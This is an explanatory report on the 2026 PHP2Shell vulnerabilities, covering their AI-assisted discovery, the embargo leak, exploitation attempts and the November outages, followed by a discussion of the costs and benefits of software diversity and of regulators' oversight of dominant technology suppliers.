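PHP runs on web servers and builds the pages that visitors see. Tzadik, Tamari and colleagues (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, put its share at 70% of all websites, including those that use WordPress, Joomla, Drupal or the software behind Wikipedia. They work at Wiz, the security company that found the flaws and had no reason to play them down. The 70% is also a share of websites, not servers, and one hosting company can run thousands of websites, so far fewer people had to install the patch than the figure suggests.

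WordPress and Drupal are separate programs, but both run on PHP. Both flaws were in PHP itself, so the variety among website builders gave no protection against them. Every PHP version released in the previous decade had at least one of the two flaws.

The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that the flaws lay in memory management and error handling, which nearly every request to a server involves. If PHP stopped a request at the wrong moment, it could leave corrupted data behind and later use it. An attacker who triggered this could run code on the server without logging in. On one common type of server, an exploit for one of the flaws worked with default settings, before any of the website's own code ran.

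### An old bug and a new exploit

People had known about part of the problem for years. Calif, the security firm that reported the first flaw, traces the history back to 2004 in *php2shell* (2026). That year Stefan Esser, who now works with Calif, found a related flaw in how PHP behaves when memory runs short. He thought it so dangerous that he kept his exploit private. In 2020 somebody reported a bug of the same kind to the PHP project, but it looked harmless and little came of the report.

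The problem surfaced again in 2024, when the French firm Quarkslab carried out PHP's first outside security audit in years. Calif credits the auditors with rediscovering it, but the PHP Foundation, a non-profit that pays some of PHP's developers, says one of those developers noticed the first signs while fixing something else the auditors had reported. Developers suspected that an attacker might be able to use the flaw, but nobody could show how.

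The PHP security team drafted several fixes, but each would have broken existing programs, created new ways to crash a server or forced changes on many outside developers who write extensions for PHP. The team made decisions by consensus, could not agree, and stopped and restarted the work for months. The PHP Foundation calls the delay a "structural failure" and has since moved towards majority decisions. PHP's wide use also made a fix harder, because any change to its core risked breaking software on most of the world's websites.

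AI changed the situation in the summer of 2026. Earlier that year the Foundation had helped to scan PHP with Anthropic's Claude Mythos, but it does not credit that scan with finding the flaws. OpenAI then invited Calif to join Patch the Planet, its programme for securing open-source software. Calif began its audit on 30 July and did not expect to find anything critical, because it assumed that every AI laboratory had already examined PHP. Within days, after "asking the right questions" about Esser's old findings, it found a first flaw, which it combined with another weakness into an attack on WordPress. It then found better variants.

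OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* reports that Calif used the company's GPT-5.6 Sol model. People suspected the flaw and told the model where to look, and the model helped show that the flaw was exploitable, which no one had managed in 2024. The PHP team had put off the repair partly because it knew of no working attack. Other projects have set bugs aside for the same reason, and their lists of those bugs are now a good place for both owners and attackers to start looking for exploitable flaws.

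Calif reported the flaw on 11 August. OpenAI reported the same underlying problem that day, and Wiz sent in further ways of attacking it on 24 August. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, adds that the security firm Trail of Bits found the same vulnerabilities during its own audit. This agreement is surprising because AI models that searched the same code in Echo's test reported mostly different flaws. Wiz's discovery is stronger evidence of independent agreement than the same-day reports, since Calif was using OpenAI's model in OpenAI's programme. When many capable teams search one popular program, several can reach the same serious flaw within weeks, even if any single scan is likely to miss it.

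*PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's view that AI found the flaws before attackers did. This is probably right, since nobody has produced evidence of an attack before October. But the hints had been public since 2020, and an attacker with a working exploit would have had good reason to use it quietly.

### Ten weeks of work and a leak

The patches appeared 71 days after Calif's report. Until then, the people who knew about the flaws kept to an embargo, agreeing to reveal nothing until everyone could update. The PHP Foundation put all its security staff on the problem, and they eventually worked weekends and around the clock. The team was also receiving many more reports than before because of AI-assisted research. Since the start of July, it had dismissed more than 100 as invalid, duplicate or impossible to reproduce. AI helped sort the reports, but a person worked on every patch.

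Someone outside the embargo agreement may have had the details of PHP2Shell four days before the patches. On 17 October, one of Amazon's honeypots, which are decoy servers that record what attackers try, received an attempt to exploit the flaw from the address of an anonymising service. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Amazon's statement that it did not know how the sender had obtained the information. A member of the embargo group may have leaked it, or somebody may have found the flaw independently. The attempt is the only known sign that PHP2Shell was used as a zero-day during the embargo.

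News of the flaws leaked on Tuesday 20 October, two days before the planned release. At about 15:00 UTC the catalogue numbers of the two flaws began to circulate online. Calif then mistakenly published a video of its exploit working. It deleted the video, but copies spread and, according to the Foundation, sped up other people's attempts to build an exploit. Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* reports that a forum user had also revealed information without knowing it was restricted. The PHP project brought the release forward by a day and told everyone to prepare.

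Early on 21 October Chainguard, which supplies ready-made software packages and had received the patch in advance like other distributors, sent its customers the repaired version before the agreed time. The Foundation objected that any attacker could now study the fix while every other PHP user was still waiting for it. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, answered that reports of working exploits justified the decision. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, argues that those reports do not hold up and that the company made the wrong decision. Amazon's evidence of an earlier attempt became public only the next day, and Amazon could not say whether any of the attempts it saw that week would have worked on a real system.

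Leaks like these are more likely when many organizations have to prepare for a fix. A company that is the only supplier of a product can keep a flaw secret until the fix is ready. Before PHP could release its patch safely, Linux distributors, hosting companies and firms such as Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, also had to prepare. Each needed some information about the flaw, and carelessness by any one of them could break the embargo.

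The PHP project released the patches for versions 8.2 and later at 14:00 UTC on 21 October. By then Amazon had been seeing exploits and attempts from several sources for 12 hours.

### Precautions, attempts and break-ins

Early reports ran three different things together: owners who switched off their own sites, attackers who tried to break in, and attackers who succeeded.

The first outages came on 20 and 21 October, when companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline while they waited for the patch or installed it. The games company Nintendo was one of the companies, and the European Union, Germany, Japan, Australia, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands issued official warnings (Greig, 2026, *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities*). The downtime shows that operators were cautious, not that anyone had hacked their sites (Popular AI,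 2026, *PHP2Shell*).

*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that exploitation attempts grew quickly after the patches. On 22 October, *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says* (Riley, 2026) put them in the millions. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) gives a smaller but better documented count from the company's own sensors, which recorded 209,276 attempts from only 414 internet addresses by 28 October. That is about 500 attempts per address, so the totals mostly reflect repeated attempts by a few hundred machines. Some attempts came from botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers, and were meant to add more machines to those networks.

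Almost all of these attempts failed. By 23 October dozens of experts had told Greig (2026, *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow*) that they knew of no successful attack, and the security company Sophos had withdrawn a report of one. The first confirmed success that Tsai records was on a honeypot run by the AI company Perplexity, with evidence dated 24 October. GreyNoise saw its first on 28 October, when one attacker broke into its vulnerable sensors twice. These servers were decoys, so no owner lost anything, but the break-ins proved that somebody had an exploit that worked outside a laboratory.

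Victims also came to light in the last week of October. Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reports that attackers linked to China compromised 24 firewalls, devices that control traffic into a network, in a campaign that reached targets in four countries. One breach was in a network linked to the US government. Tsai quotes a finding by the security company Dream that an apparently Chinese, AI-assisted campaign had taken full control of 25 servers, some in a US government-affiliated environment. Both reports probably describe the same campaign, so the two numbers should not be added together. The attackers needed a second exploit to gain full control, because PHP2Shell gave them only the limited rights of the PHP program.

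| Type of event | Count | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Owners take sites offline as a precaution | Hundreds of websites by 21 October | Greig |
| Attempt before the patches | 1 seen on 17 October | Amazon, quoted by Tsai |
| Attempts after the details leaked | 209,276 by 28 October, on one company's sensors | GreyNoise |
| Successful attacks on those sensors | 2 by 28 October, both by one attacker | GreyNoise |
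| Successful attacks on real systems | 24 firewalls | Corvin |
| Successful attacks on real systems, probably the same ones | 25 servers | Dream, quoted by Tsai |

### Why the mass attack did not come

Experts had expected much worse. When the news broke, Greig wrote that most attackers could use AI to build a working exploit in under an hour and that a wave of break-ins would follow the patch. Whittaker (2026) concluded on 30 October in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* that mass website hacks had been largely averted.

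Incident responders gave much of the credit to randomised memory layout, which defeated exploits that had worked on researchers' test machines. Spencer McIntyre of VulnCheck described many of the exploits in circulation as "garbage and nonfunctional", and the security firm watchTowr noted that people had used AI to produce a variety of them. The failed attacks did not crash many websites, probably because a PHP server normally replaces a crashed process with a new one.

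Busy servers were also harder to exploit. Tsai relays an explanation from the computer scientist Steve Bagley, as summarised by a viewer of his video. The exploit depends on the server's memory staying in a predictable order between requests. That is easy to arrange on a test machine with a single user, but on a real server other visitors keep disturbing the order.

Neither obstacle is permanent. VulnCheck built its own method of getting past memory randomisation, though McIntyre called the work "far from trivial" and knew of nobody else who had done it publicly. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher at Expel, thought randomisation hindered mass attacks much more than targeted ones. This fits what happened, since the real victims appear to have been hit by one skilled campaign. The ten-week head start also helped, because protective filters and repaired packages were ready when the news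 broke. The hosting company DreamHost had updated its entire network by the day after the release.

Of the four conditions for a system-wide failure, PHP2Shell clearly met two: a very large number of systems shared the flaws, and several groups found them. Attackers did not use the flaws widely before patches arrived, and there is no report of damage spreading to third parties. The emergency response, however, took place in many countries at once. PHP2Shell was therefore a shock to the people who maintain websites but, so far, only a near miss for the web. The response probably took a lot of labour, as it did for Log4Shell, but nobody has yet published a total.

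### Exposure that remained in November

The patches did not reach most servers quickly. On 22 October, Censys, a company that scans the internet, counted more than 41 million PHP services on affected versions and about one million on a repaired release, so roughly 2% had been repaired after a day. Many of the others had no patch to install, because the PHP project no longer repairs versions older than 8.2. Cisco Talos estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never receive a patch. VirusTotal found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, and at least 758,000 of them, or 15%, publicly showed an unsupported version. This share is a minimum because it excludes servers that hide their version.

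Hutchins added that someone had built a scanner that identifies vulnerable servers remotely, so several groups probably already had lists of targets. An attacker would still need a reliable exploit to use them. In late October, Wiz still knew of no public exploit that worked against an arbitrary server, although some of its partners had shown it private exploits that worked against a variety of targets.

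PHP had other flaws of the same severity. One became public on 23 October, two days after the PHP2Shell patches (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*). The project did not announce a fix until 19 November, so the details were available to attackers for almost four weeks while owners had nothing to install. The November release repaired seven critical flaws, one of which resulted from an incomplete October fix for PHP2Shell (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). Owners who had rushed to update in October therefore had to update again.

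It is too early to say that PHP2Shell is over. The first confirmed successful attacks were on honeypots, which record everything, but a compromised server without that logging may show no sign of a break-in for months. Attackers who wanted secrets would avoid drawing attention, as Charney argued in 2004.

Java4Shell, the flaw in Java software that became public in November, is likely to be even harder to measure. Scanners could count exposed PHP servers within a day because so many are visible from the internet. But Java products usually come with their components packed inside, as Log4Shell showed, so a few weeks of reports are not enough to tell how much damage Java4Shell will do.

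### Nine outages in six days

On 12 November, Microsoft's e-mail and meeting services failed, and eight other large organisations had outages over the next five days. In *Incidents in the news*, the engineer Hochstein (2026) collected what each had said about the cause. None of the reporting on the outages described an attack.

| Date | Organisation | What failed | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
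| 12–13 November | Microsoft 365 | E-mail and meetings in more than 70 countries, for almost 24 hours | Set out in a detailed preliminary report to customers |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | All US departures, for about four hours | A communications network overloaded with connection attempts, possibly set off by a new router in Arkansas |
| 13 November | Workday | Payroll and timekeeping | Services at a back-up site unexpectedly wrote to live databases |
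| 13 November | Anthropic | Claude | None given |
| 16 November | United Airlines | Pilots' applications and aircraft weight data, for about an hour and a half | None given |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Payments and access to accounts | A software bug in hardware systems on its own premises |
| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | Its classified internal network, which slowed down | A patch for the October PHP flaws |
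| 17 November | Apple | iCloud, Apple Pay and other services | An internal update |
| 17 November | Marriott | Sign-in on its website and app | None given |

The outages varied widely in scale. *'The whole internet screams at once'* (Gioino, 2026) gives figures from Downdetector, a website where people report that a service isn't working. Microsoft's outage drew nearly 3.9 million complaints in the United States and was the largest on the site since Amazon's cloud service failed in October 2025. Chase drew about 90,000, some 165 times its normal level, and Apple about 81,000. The NSA's problem would hardly have appeared there, since the public does not use its classified network.

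### The claim that rushed patching was to blame

Bank executives and the NSA told Congress that the outages were related to fixing vulnerabilities. Senator Mark Warner also blamed organisations racing to repair flaws that AI now finds faster than companies can fix them. The witnesses' account deserves some weight, because a bank knows what its own staff changed and when, and outsiders usually don't. But it is more comfortable for a bank to blame a flood of AI discoveries than its own carelessness, and the NSA had just had a similar outage.

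The stated causes give the claim much less support. The NSA outage is the only one that reporting explicitly ties to patching vulnerabilities. Apple's faulty update and Chase's software bug could each have come from a hurried security fix, but neither company has said so. The FAA pointed to a new router and unstable old equipment, and Workday to services at its disaster-recovery site, which is hard to describe as patching. United, Marriott and Anthropic gave no cause, so their outages are not evidence either way.

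The operators' own changes connect these outages better than patches do. The NSA, Apple, Workday and probably the FAA were all changing or testing something when their problems began, as CrowdStrike was in 2024. But security patches are only one reason to change a system, and large organisations change theirs every day.

Mark Giles, research director at the company that owns Downdetector, thought the timing looked like "a bit of a coincidence". His data partly support this. US complaints reached 6.4 million in the seven days to 17 November, four times the usual number, but Microsoft alone accounted for 3.9 million. Without Microsoft, the total was about 2.5 million, roughly one and a half times that of a typical week. Downdetector counts an outage as large when one company draws more than 50,000 US complaints in a day. It recorded four large outages that week, compared with a usual rate of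 slightly more than one. If large outages happened at random at a constant rate, a week with four or more would be expected once or twice a year. Two weeks in the previous year had more than four.

The number of services affected on the last day, 17 November, is harder to attribute to chance. Downdetector flagged 67 American services, against about 16 on a typical day, the most of any day that year. Some of those may have been knock-on effects, since many services rely on a few large providers and people tend to blame whichever application they are using.

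Giles also pointed out that, leaving out the pandemic years, outages in Britain and the United States had become rarer since about 2022. This trend is weak evidence against Warner, because most of it came before the flood of AI discoveries began in April 2026. October 2026 is a more useful comparison. Microsoft's largest monthly release to date and the emergency PHP patches both came out that month, yet Downdetector recorded few outages. If patches caused outages as soon as they appeared, October should have been worse than November. The comparison isn't decisive, because the median organisation takes 43 days to install a patch, so October's patches would still have been going in during the middle of November. The NSA's outage came 27 days after the PHP release, which fits such a delay.

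Giles offered another explanation, a cycle he has seen in banking over the past three or four years. A bank launches something new and spends less on resilience, failures increase, customers complain, and the bank invests in resilience again. He did not claim that this had happened at Chase.

### How patching pressure could connect different systems

Even if the claim about November is unproven, its mechanism is sound and differs from those in the earlier models. In a monoculture, one flaw or one faulty file disables many machines. Under patching pressure, outages can coincide because organisations are all hurrying to patch, even if they share no software.

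Suppose that 100 large organisations run 100 different software stacks and that each has a 1% chance of a serious outage in any week. On average one of them fails per week, which is close to Downdetector's count, and the chance that four or more fail in the same week is about 2%. Then suppose that AI finds many flaws in all the stacks at about the same time. Each organisation has more patches to install and less time to test them, so for a few weeks its chance of an outage rises to 3%. The chance that four or more fail in the same week is then about 35%. The stacks share no flaws, and an investigator could trace each failure to its own technical cause without finding a link to the others.

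Eckhardt and Lee's formula for separately written programs applies here with weeks in place of inputs. When some weeks are hard for two organisations, they fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. Running different software does not remove that effect, and it may add to the pressure because an organisation with several systems has several streams of patches to test.

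The pressure to patch quickly rose sharply in 2026, for reasons largely unrelated to any one product. Owners had many more published flaws to repair and less time to repair them, and with PHP2Shell nearly everyone who ran a website was also told to update immediately. The mechanism was therefore probably at work to some degree in November, but the evidence does not show that it was strong enough to explain the cluster of outages.

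Three of the nine outages were broad shocks on their own. Microsoft's outage hit organisations in more than 70 countries because so many had bought the same service, which makes it the clearest case of concentration. The FAA's outage stopped the airline industry across the United States because every flight depended on a single network. Chase's outage spread to customers of other banks, including Wells Fargo, through the payments that link them. Each of the other six was largely confined to one organisation and its customers. Most of them ended within hours, and there is no evidence yet that the nine were a single system-wide failure.

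Several facts needed to settle the question were still missing soon afterwards. The FAA's explanation was a hypothesis, Microsoft's report was preliminary, and three organisations had given no explanation. Investigators would need each operator's record of changes, including the date of every security patch and how much testing it skipped, but companies rarely publish such records. No US agency keeps a running count of outages, so nobody can compare the November rate with an official figure for earlier years.

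## What deliberate diversification costs and what could replace it

An organisation that runs a second software stack pays for it every year and has more patching to do, but benefits only when the first stack fails. Published figures cover only parts of this cost.

### The costs of a second stack

A buyer who splits an order between two suppliers usually loses volume discounts from both. Bruce Schneier, in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), estimated that running two systems would take less than twice the money and expertise of running one, since some of each carries over, but that the firm would lose significant economies of scale.

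The amount of testing grows faster than the number of products a firm uses. A firm that allows two operating systems, two databases and two web servers has eight possible combinations, and an in-house program that works on one may fail on another. People also lose time when files and tools from one system do not work properly on another. Internet providers often buy all their routers from a single vendor, and *Would Diversity Really Increase the Robustness of the Routing Infrastructure* (Caballero, Kampouris and colleagues, 2007) lists simpler operation, uniform training and interoperability among the reasons.

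A firm that runs more systems also has more flaws to track, which was RedMonk's objection to mixed desktops in 2003. The list of flaws for each system has since grown much longer, though any one firm has to act on only a fraction of them.

Running two systems slows patching if the same staff have to cover both. In the earlier backlog example, a firm that could repair 40 flaws a month had a backlog that peaked at about 270 and cleared in under two and a half years. Suppose the firm adds a second system with just as many flaws and divides its staff equally. Each system then gets 20 repairs a month, and its backlog peaks at about 580 and takes about seven and a half years to clear.

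Most of these costs depend on the number of different systems, not the number of machines. A bank can spread the pay of a second team of specialists over 50,000 PCs, but a clinic with 20 PCs cannot. Diversity within an organisation is therefore mainly an option for large ones.

### When a firm gains from diversity

In the four-platform example, diversity made total failure rarer but left the average loss unchanged. *Correlated Failures, Diversification, and Information Security Risk Management* (Chen, Kataria and Krishnan, 2011) models how diversity can also lower the average loss, because machines that fail together have to wait for repair.

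The model has two systems. Attacks on the first arrive at a rate a, and attacks on the second at a rate ma, where m depends on the systems' market shares. Some attacks, at a rate ca, exploit a flaw that both systems contain. If m is 1, the formulas imply that the average number of machines that fail each year doesn't depend on c or on how the firm divides its machines between the systems. But the machines fail in larger groups if the firm uses only one system or if c is large, and technicians can repair only so many at a time.

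Suppose a firm has 100 machines, its technicians repair ten a day, and each system suffers one successful attack a year, which disables every machine running it. With one system, all 100 machines fail at once and wait about five days on average for repair. With two systems, 50 machines fail at a time, twice a year, and wait about two and a half days on average.

| Arrangement | Machine-days lost per year |
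|---|---|
| One system | 505 |
| Two systems | 255 |
| Two systems, and a fifth of the attacks on each also work on the other | 305 |
| Two systems, each with its own technicians who repair five a day | 510 |
| One system and twice as many technicians | 253 |

The saving from running two systems disappears if each technician can repair only one of them. To gain anything, a firm therefore has to pay for staff who know both, or for more staff. It could also get the same saving by keeping one system and doubling the number of technicians.

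Chen and colleagues proved that if attackers strike the two systems at similar rates, anyone who dislikes risk should prefer the mixture to either system alone. If attackers strike one system far more often, the firm does better to use only the other. This comparison covers only failures, so the firm must still weigh any reduction in them against the cost of the second stack. *On Software Diversification, Correlated Failures and Risk Management*, apparently an earlier version of the study, contrasts the result with insurance and investment, where spreading risk leaves the expected loss unchanged and so appeals only to people who dislike risk. Diversifying software can lower the expected loss, so even a firm that cares only about its average loss can gain.

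AI affects both m and c. Attackers have tended to ignore rare systems because exploits were expensive. AI makes exploits cheaper, which pushes m towards 1, where a mixture beats either system alone. But AI also makes it easier to attack a library that both systems contain, which raises c. A manager cannot look up either value, so the model is more useful for showing what the decision depends on than for making it.

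### Attacks that diversity stops and attacks it helps

In 2007 the US Air Force was moving to a single standard set of software for all its new desktop computers. Its chief information officer's staff asked for a workshop with 18 speakers on the security risks. The speakers included Stephanie Forrest, whose group had proposed artificial diversity ten years earlier, and John Knight, who had helped run the experiment with 27 programs. Ken Birman and Fred Schneider (not the cryptographer Bruce Schneier), both of Cornell University, wrote up the conclusions in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (2008) and then in an article, *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (2009).

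Birman and Schneider classified attacks by whose mistake they exploit. A configuration attack exploits a mistake by an administrator or user, such as an unsafe setting. Uniformity helps against these attacks because experts can build one secure configuration and copy it everywhere. In a varied network, somebody has probably set up at least one machine badly.

A technology attack exploits a programming mistake, and a monoculture makes it worse because every machine contains the same mistake. Birman and Schneider recommended artificial diversity against these attacks, and wanted the Air Force to move quickly to Windows Vista for its randomised memory layout. They warned that this defence turns many break-ins into crashes, which is little help to a military unit that needs its computers to keep running.

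A trust attack exploits the way machines on a network rely on one another. An intruder who takes over one machine can use it to reach the rest. Diversity helps this intruder, who can choose among several systems with different flaws. Birman and Schneider proposed redesigning the network so that machines trust each other less.

The workshop participants concluded that the Air Force should go ahead with its uniform desktops and add artificial diversity to them. Their advice depended on the belief that configuration attacks were the most common kind, though they acknowledged having no data on this. They also expected attackers to change methods once the easy mistakes had gone. Verizon's 2026 figures suggest that attackers have done so, since exploited vulnerabilities began 31% of breaches, more than any other method. That strengthens the case for diversity, although most breaches still began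 in some other way. NotPetya combined a technology attack on the Windows file-sharing flaw with a trust attack that used a stolen administrator login.

Birman and Schneider added that a successful standard is a monoculture. If a web standard contains a dangerous feature, every browser that follows it correctly has the same weakness, even if each team wrote its code differently.

### Why firms buy too little diversity

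If the 1,000 firms in the earlier example moved from one platform to four, the chance of all of them failing in the same year would drop from 5% to about 6 in a million, though each firm's own chance would stay at 5%. A firm that switched would pay for retraining and incompatibility, while the benefit would go to everyone who depends on some firms still working. Economists call such an effect on outsiders an externality.

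Crosignani and colleagues estimate that the companies they studied that were infected by NotPetya bore only about a fifth of the combined loss, and their customers bore the rest. The estimate of the customers' losses is very uncertain, but even if the true figure is much lower, a company that counts only its own losses will spend too little on prevention.

A firm can also benefit from failing at the same time as its rivals. In 2019 an outage at AeroData, which supplies flight-planning services, halted Southwest, United, American and Delta together, so stranded passengers could not simply switch to a competitor. But a firm can also have an advantage if it stays up while its rivals fail. Southwest and Alaska, for example, stayed up during the CrowdStrike outage. Which incentive is stronger probably depends on how easily customers can change supplier.

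Insurers could discourage dangerous choices by charging more for them, but they rely on their customers not all claiming at once. Suppose one insurer covers 1,000 firms for $1 million each and pays $50 million in an average year, however many platforms there are. If the firms fail independently, the insurer's once-in-200-years loss is about $70 million. If the firms divide equally among four platforms, that loss is $500 million. If they all run one platform, the insurer loses $1 billion about once every 20 years.

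Insurers have responded by limiting their cover. Merck's insurers refused to pay for its NotPetya losses, arguing that the attack was an act of war, but a New Jersey appeals court rejected that argument in 2023. That year Lloyd's of London, a large insurance market, began requiring its members' cyber policies to exclude the most damaging state-backed attacks. Parametrix expected insurance to cover only a small part of the CrowdStrike losses. Insurers are therefore least willing to cover the losses that diversity would reduce most.

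Setting a premium that rewards diversity is also difficult. According to the abstract of *Cyber Security Risk Management* (2011), insurers cannot observe how well a firm protects itself, and firms cannot always prove what a breach cost them. According to *Managing Interdependent Information Security Risks* (Zhao, Xue and Whinston, 2013), insurance does not correct the poor investment decisions that firms make when their risks depend on one another. A premium reflects the claims an insurer expects from a firm, so it leaves out losses to the firm's uninsured customers, who make no claims on that policy.

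Zhao and colleagues also examined managed security services, in which many firms pay one specialist to protect them. A specialist has a reason to consider how a break-in at one client could harm another. But all its clients also depend on it, as CrowdStrike's did in 2024.

### Where to put diversity first

An organisation can get much of the benefit without diversifying every system. Backups, recovery tools and the servers that record users' identities should come first, because they are few and technicians need them to rebuild everything else. Maersk had about 150 domain controllers and some 45,000 PCs to rebuild, so putting a handful of the controllers on a second system would have cost far less than diversifying the PCs.

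Junqueira, Bhagwan and colleagues, in *Surviving Internet Catastrophes* (2005), worked out how many backup copies this takes. Their method lists the operating system and network services on each computer and chooses a group in which no product appears on every machine. For example, if one copy is on a Windows machine with Microsoft's web server and the other is on a Unix machine with the Apache web server, no exploit for a single product can destroy both. If no such pair is available, three machines can work, as long as no product runs on all three.

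The method was tested on the mix of software already running on computers at the University of California, San Diego. With fewer than three copies, data had a more than 99% chance of surviving an attack that used one exploit. Fewer than five copies were enough to survive an attack that used two. Since AI makes it easier to prepare several exploits, five is now the safer number to plan for. Always choosing the smallest safe group of machines would fill those that run rare systems with other people's backups, so the method limits how many copies any one machine stores. Its main weakness is that it relies on a list of products, which doesn't show when two of them contain the same library.

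For ordinary machines, it matters which machine runs which software, as well as what mix of software is in use. O'Donnell and Sethu (2004), in *On achieving software diversity for improved network security using distributed coloring algorithms*, treated assigning software to machines like colouring a map so that neighbouring countries differ. Each machine receives one of several packages, chosen so that an intruder who controls it cannot use the same attack on the machines it communicates with. In simulations on a network built from their university's e-mail logs, combining several ways of assigning the packages withstood attacks better than any one way alone.

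Caballero and colleagues gave almost the opposite advice for internet routers because they were studying a different danger. They asked whether a network stays connected if every router of one make fails at once, for example after a defective update. Suppose ten routers of two makes stand in a line, and an attack that works on only one make spreads from neighbour to neighbour. If the makes alternate, the attack can take only one router, but if one make crashes, the five still working are cut off from one another. If the first five are one make and the last five the other, the attack can take five routers, but after a crash the other five can still communicate.

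Caballero and colleagues found, using maps of real providers' networks, that it usually worked best to divide a network into equal, unbroken regions, each with its own make of router. In a network of 604 routers belonging to the provider Sprint, the half that survived a failure stayed almost fully connected. Assigning makes according to each router's importance did little better than assigning them at random. For large providers, whose backbone routers do a different job from the ones that serve customers, it worked best to vary the software within each group separately. The study measured only whether routers could still reach each other, so the surviving half might not have enough capacity for the traffic.

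The two results suggest different arrangements within and between offices. Inside an office, where an intruder moves from machine to machine, neighbouring machines should differ. Between offices, where a supplier's mistake can hit everything at once, it is better to put whole sites on different products so that each site works or fails as a unit. Either plan fails if the products are not really different. *Software Diversity for Improved Network Security* (2017) accounts for shared flaws when choosing where to place products, which would mean treating Chrome and Edge as nearly the same product.

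### Cheaper substitutes

Using separate programs reduces the number of systems that share a flaw, which is one of the four links in the monoculture argument. Other measures can break the same link or a later one, often for less money.

| Measure | Link that it breaks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting in a memory-safe language | Many systems share a flaw | Mistakes in the program's logic |
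| Staged updates | Many systems share a flaw | Flaws already installed everywhere |
| Funding for shared open-source code | Attackers find the flaw while it is still open | Users who do not install the fix |
| Artificial diversity | Attackers use the flaw widely before patches arrive | Crashes, and flaws in the design |
| Segmentation | Damage spreads | Faults sent by a supplier to every segment |
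| Least privilege | Damage spreads | Products that need high privileges to work |

Least privilege means giving each person and program only the rights they need. Maersk's technology chief guessed that NotPetya would have reached less than 1% of the machines it did if accounts had not had permanent administrator rights. That is one executive's guess about one attack, but the reduction he describes is much larger than that from running two operating systems, which would have saved only about half the machines.

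Staged updates would have done as much as diversification against the CrowdStrike error. If the company had sent its file to 1% of customers' machines first and noticed the crashes before continuing, about 85,000 computers would have failed instead of 8.5 million. Staging does make the last customers wait longer for protection. Attacks begin about two days after working exploit code becomes public, so suppliers can still release an urgent patch in stages if each stage lasts hours rather than weeks.

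Rewriting programs in a language such as Rust removes many memory errors at once. Josh Aas of ISRG expects these rewrites to continue even as AI cleans up older code, because some projects will have too many flaws to fix one by one. But more than two-fifths of the vulnerabilities in C programs would remain, according to an estimate quoted by Vogel and colleagues.

Funding the maintainers of shared code protects the most users for each dollar, because one repair serves everybody who installs it. After the PHP flaws, Quintin wrote that companies should contribute money and people, which several had already begun to do. Poireault (2026), in *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*, counted at least five new programmes announced between May and July, including Lightwell, from IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat, and Akrites, from the Linux Foundation. The US government started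 its own, Gold Eagle, to coordinate the reporting and repair of flaws.

People who can fix flaws are scarcer than people who can find them. OpenSSL's security team told Poireault that it used to receive about nine reports and enquiries a month and now receives roughly 70. In May Torvalds complained that researchers using the same AI tools were reporting the same flaws to the Linux security list. A security chief at Chainguard said that banks had used AI to find flaws they were not equipped to fix. Spending money only on finding more flaws would lengthen the queues of reports and repairs.

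None of these measures fully protects a customer against a privileged product like CrowdStrike's. Segmentation does not stop a file that goes to every segment, least privilege does not apply to a program that needs control of the machine, and the supplier controls staging unless it gives customers a choice. For such products, an organisation that must keep running has a good reason to pay for a second supplier.

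### What regulators do about concentration

Financial regulators in Europe have chosen to supervise dominant technology suppliers instead of limiting their market share. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to assess how far they depend on a single supplier and to plan how they would leave it. It also allows EU authorities to oversee the most important suppliers directly. National Technology's *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector* reports that the authorities designated 19 such suppliers, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, IBM, Microsoft and Bloomberg.

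The UK's version of this oversight began on 13 July 2026 with four "critical third parties", the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Three regulators oversee them jointly and, according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*, can demand information and make and enforce rules. The law does not limit how many firms the Treasury may designate. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) adds that oversight covers only the resilience of services to UK financial firms, which remain responsible for managing their own suppliers.

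Financial regulators are likely to supervise AI companies next. In January 2026, a committee of British MPs recommended that the Treasury designate the major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties by the end of the year, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. The first four designations included no specialist AI developer. In the EU, officials indicated at a meeting in Paris on 2 December that such developers could come under direct supervision through DORA, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026).

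These rules have produced an official record of failures, which the November outages lacked. *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (Walker, 2026) describes the first annual report, in which EU regulators called technology risk highly interconnected and international. If outside suppliers cause a third of failures, better supervision of them would still leave financial firms to deal with the other two-thirds themselves.

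Supervision may make a dominant supplier less likely to fail, but it does not reduce the number of firms that stop when that supplier fails. The rules also have gaps where recent shocks occurred, since they cover finance but not airlines, hospitals or ports. None of the four suppliers Britain has designated is a security supplier like CrowdStrike, and a regulator cannot easily designate a volunteer project such as PHP, which is not a company. No regulator has adopted the 50% limit on operating systems that Geer and his co-authors proposed in 2003.

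### Whether AI makes second versions cheap

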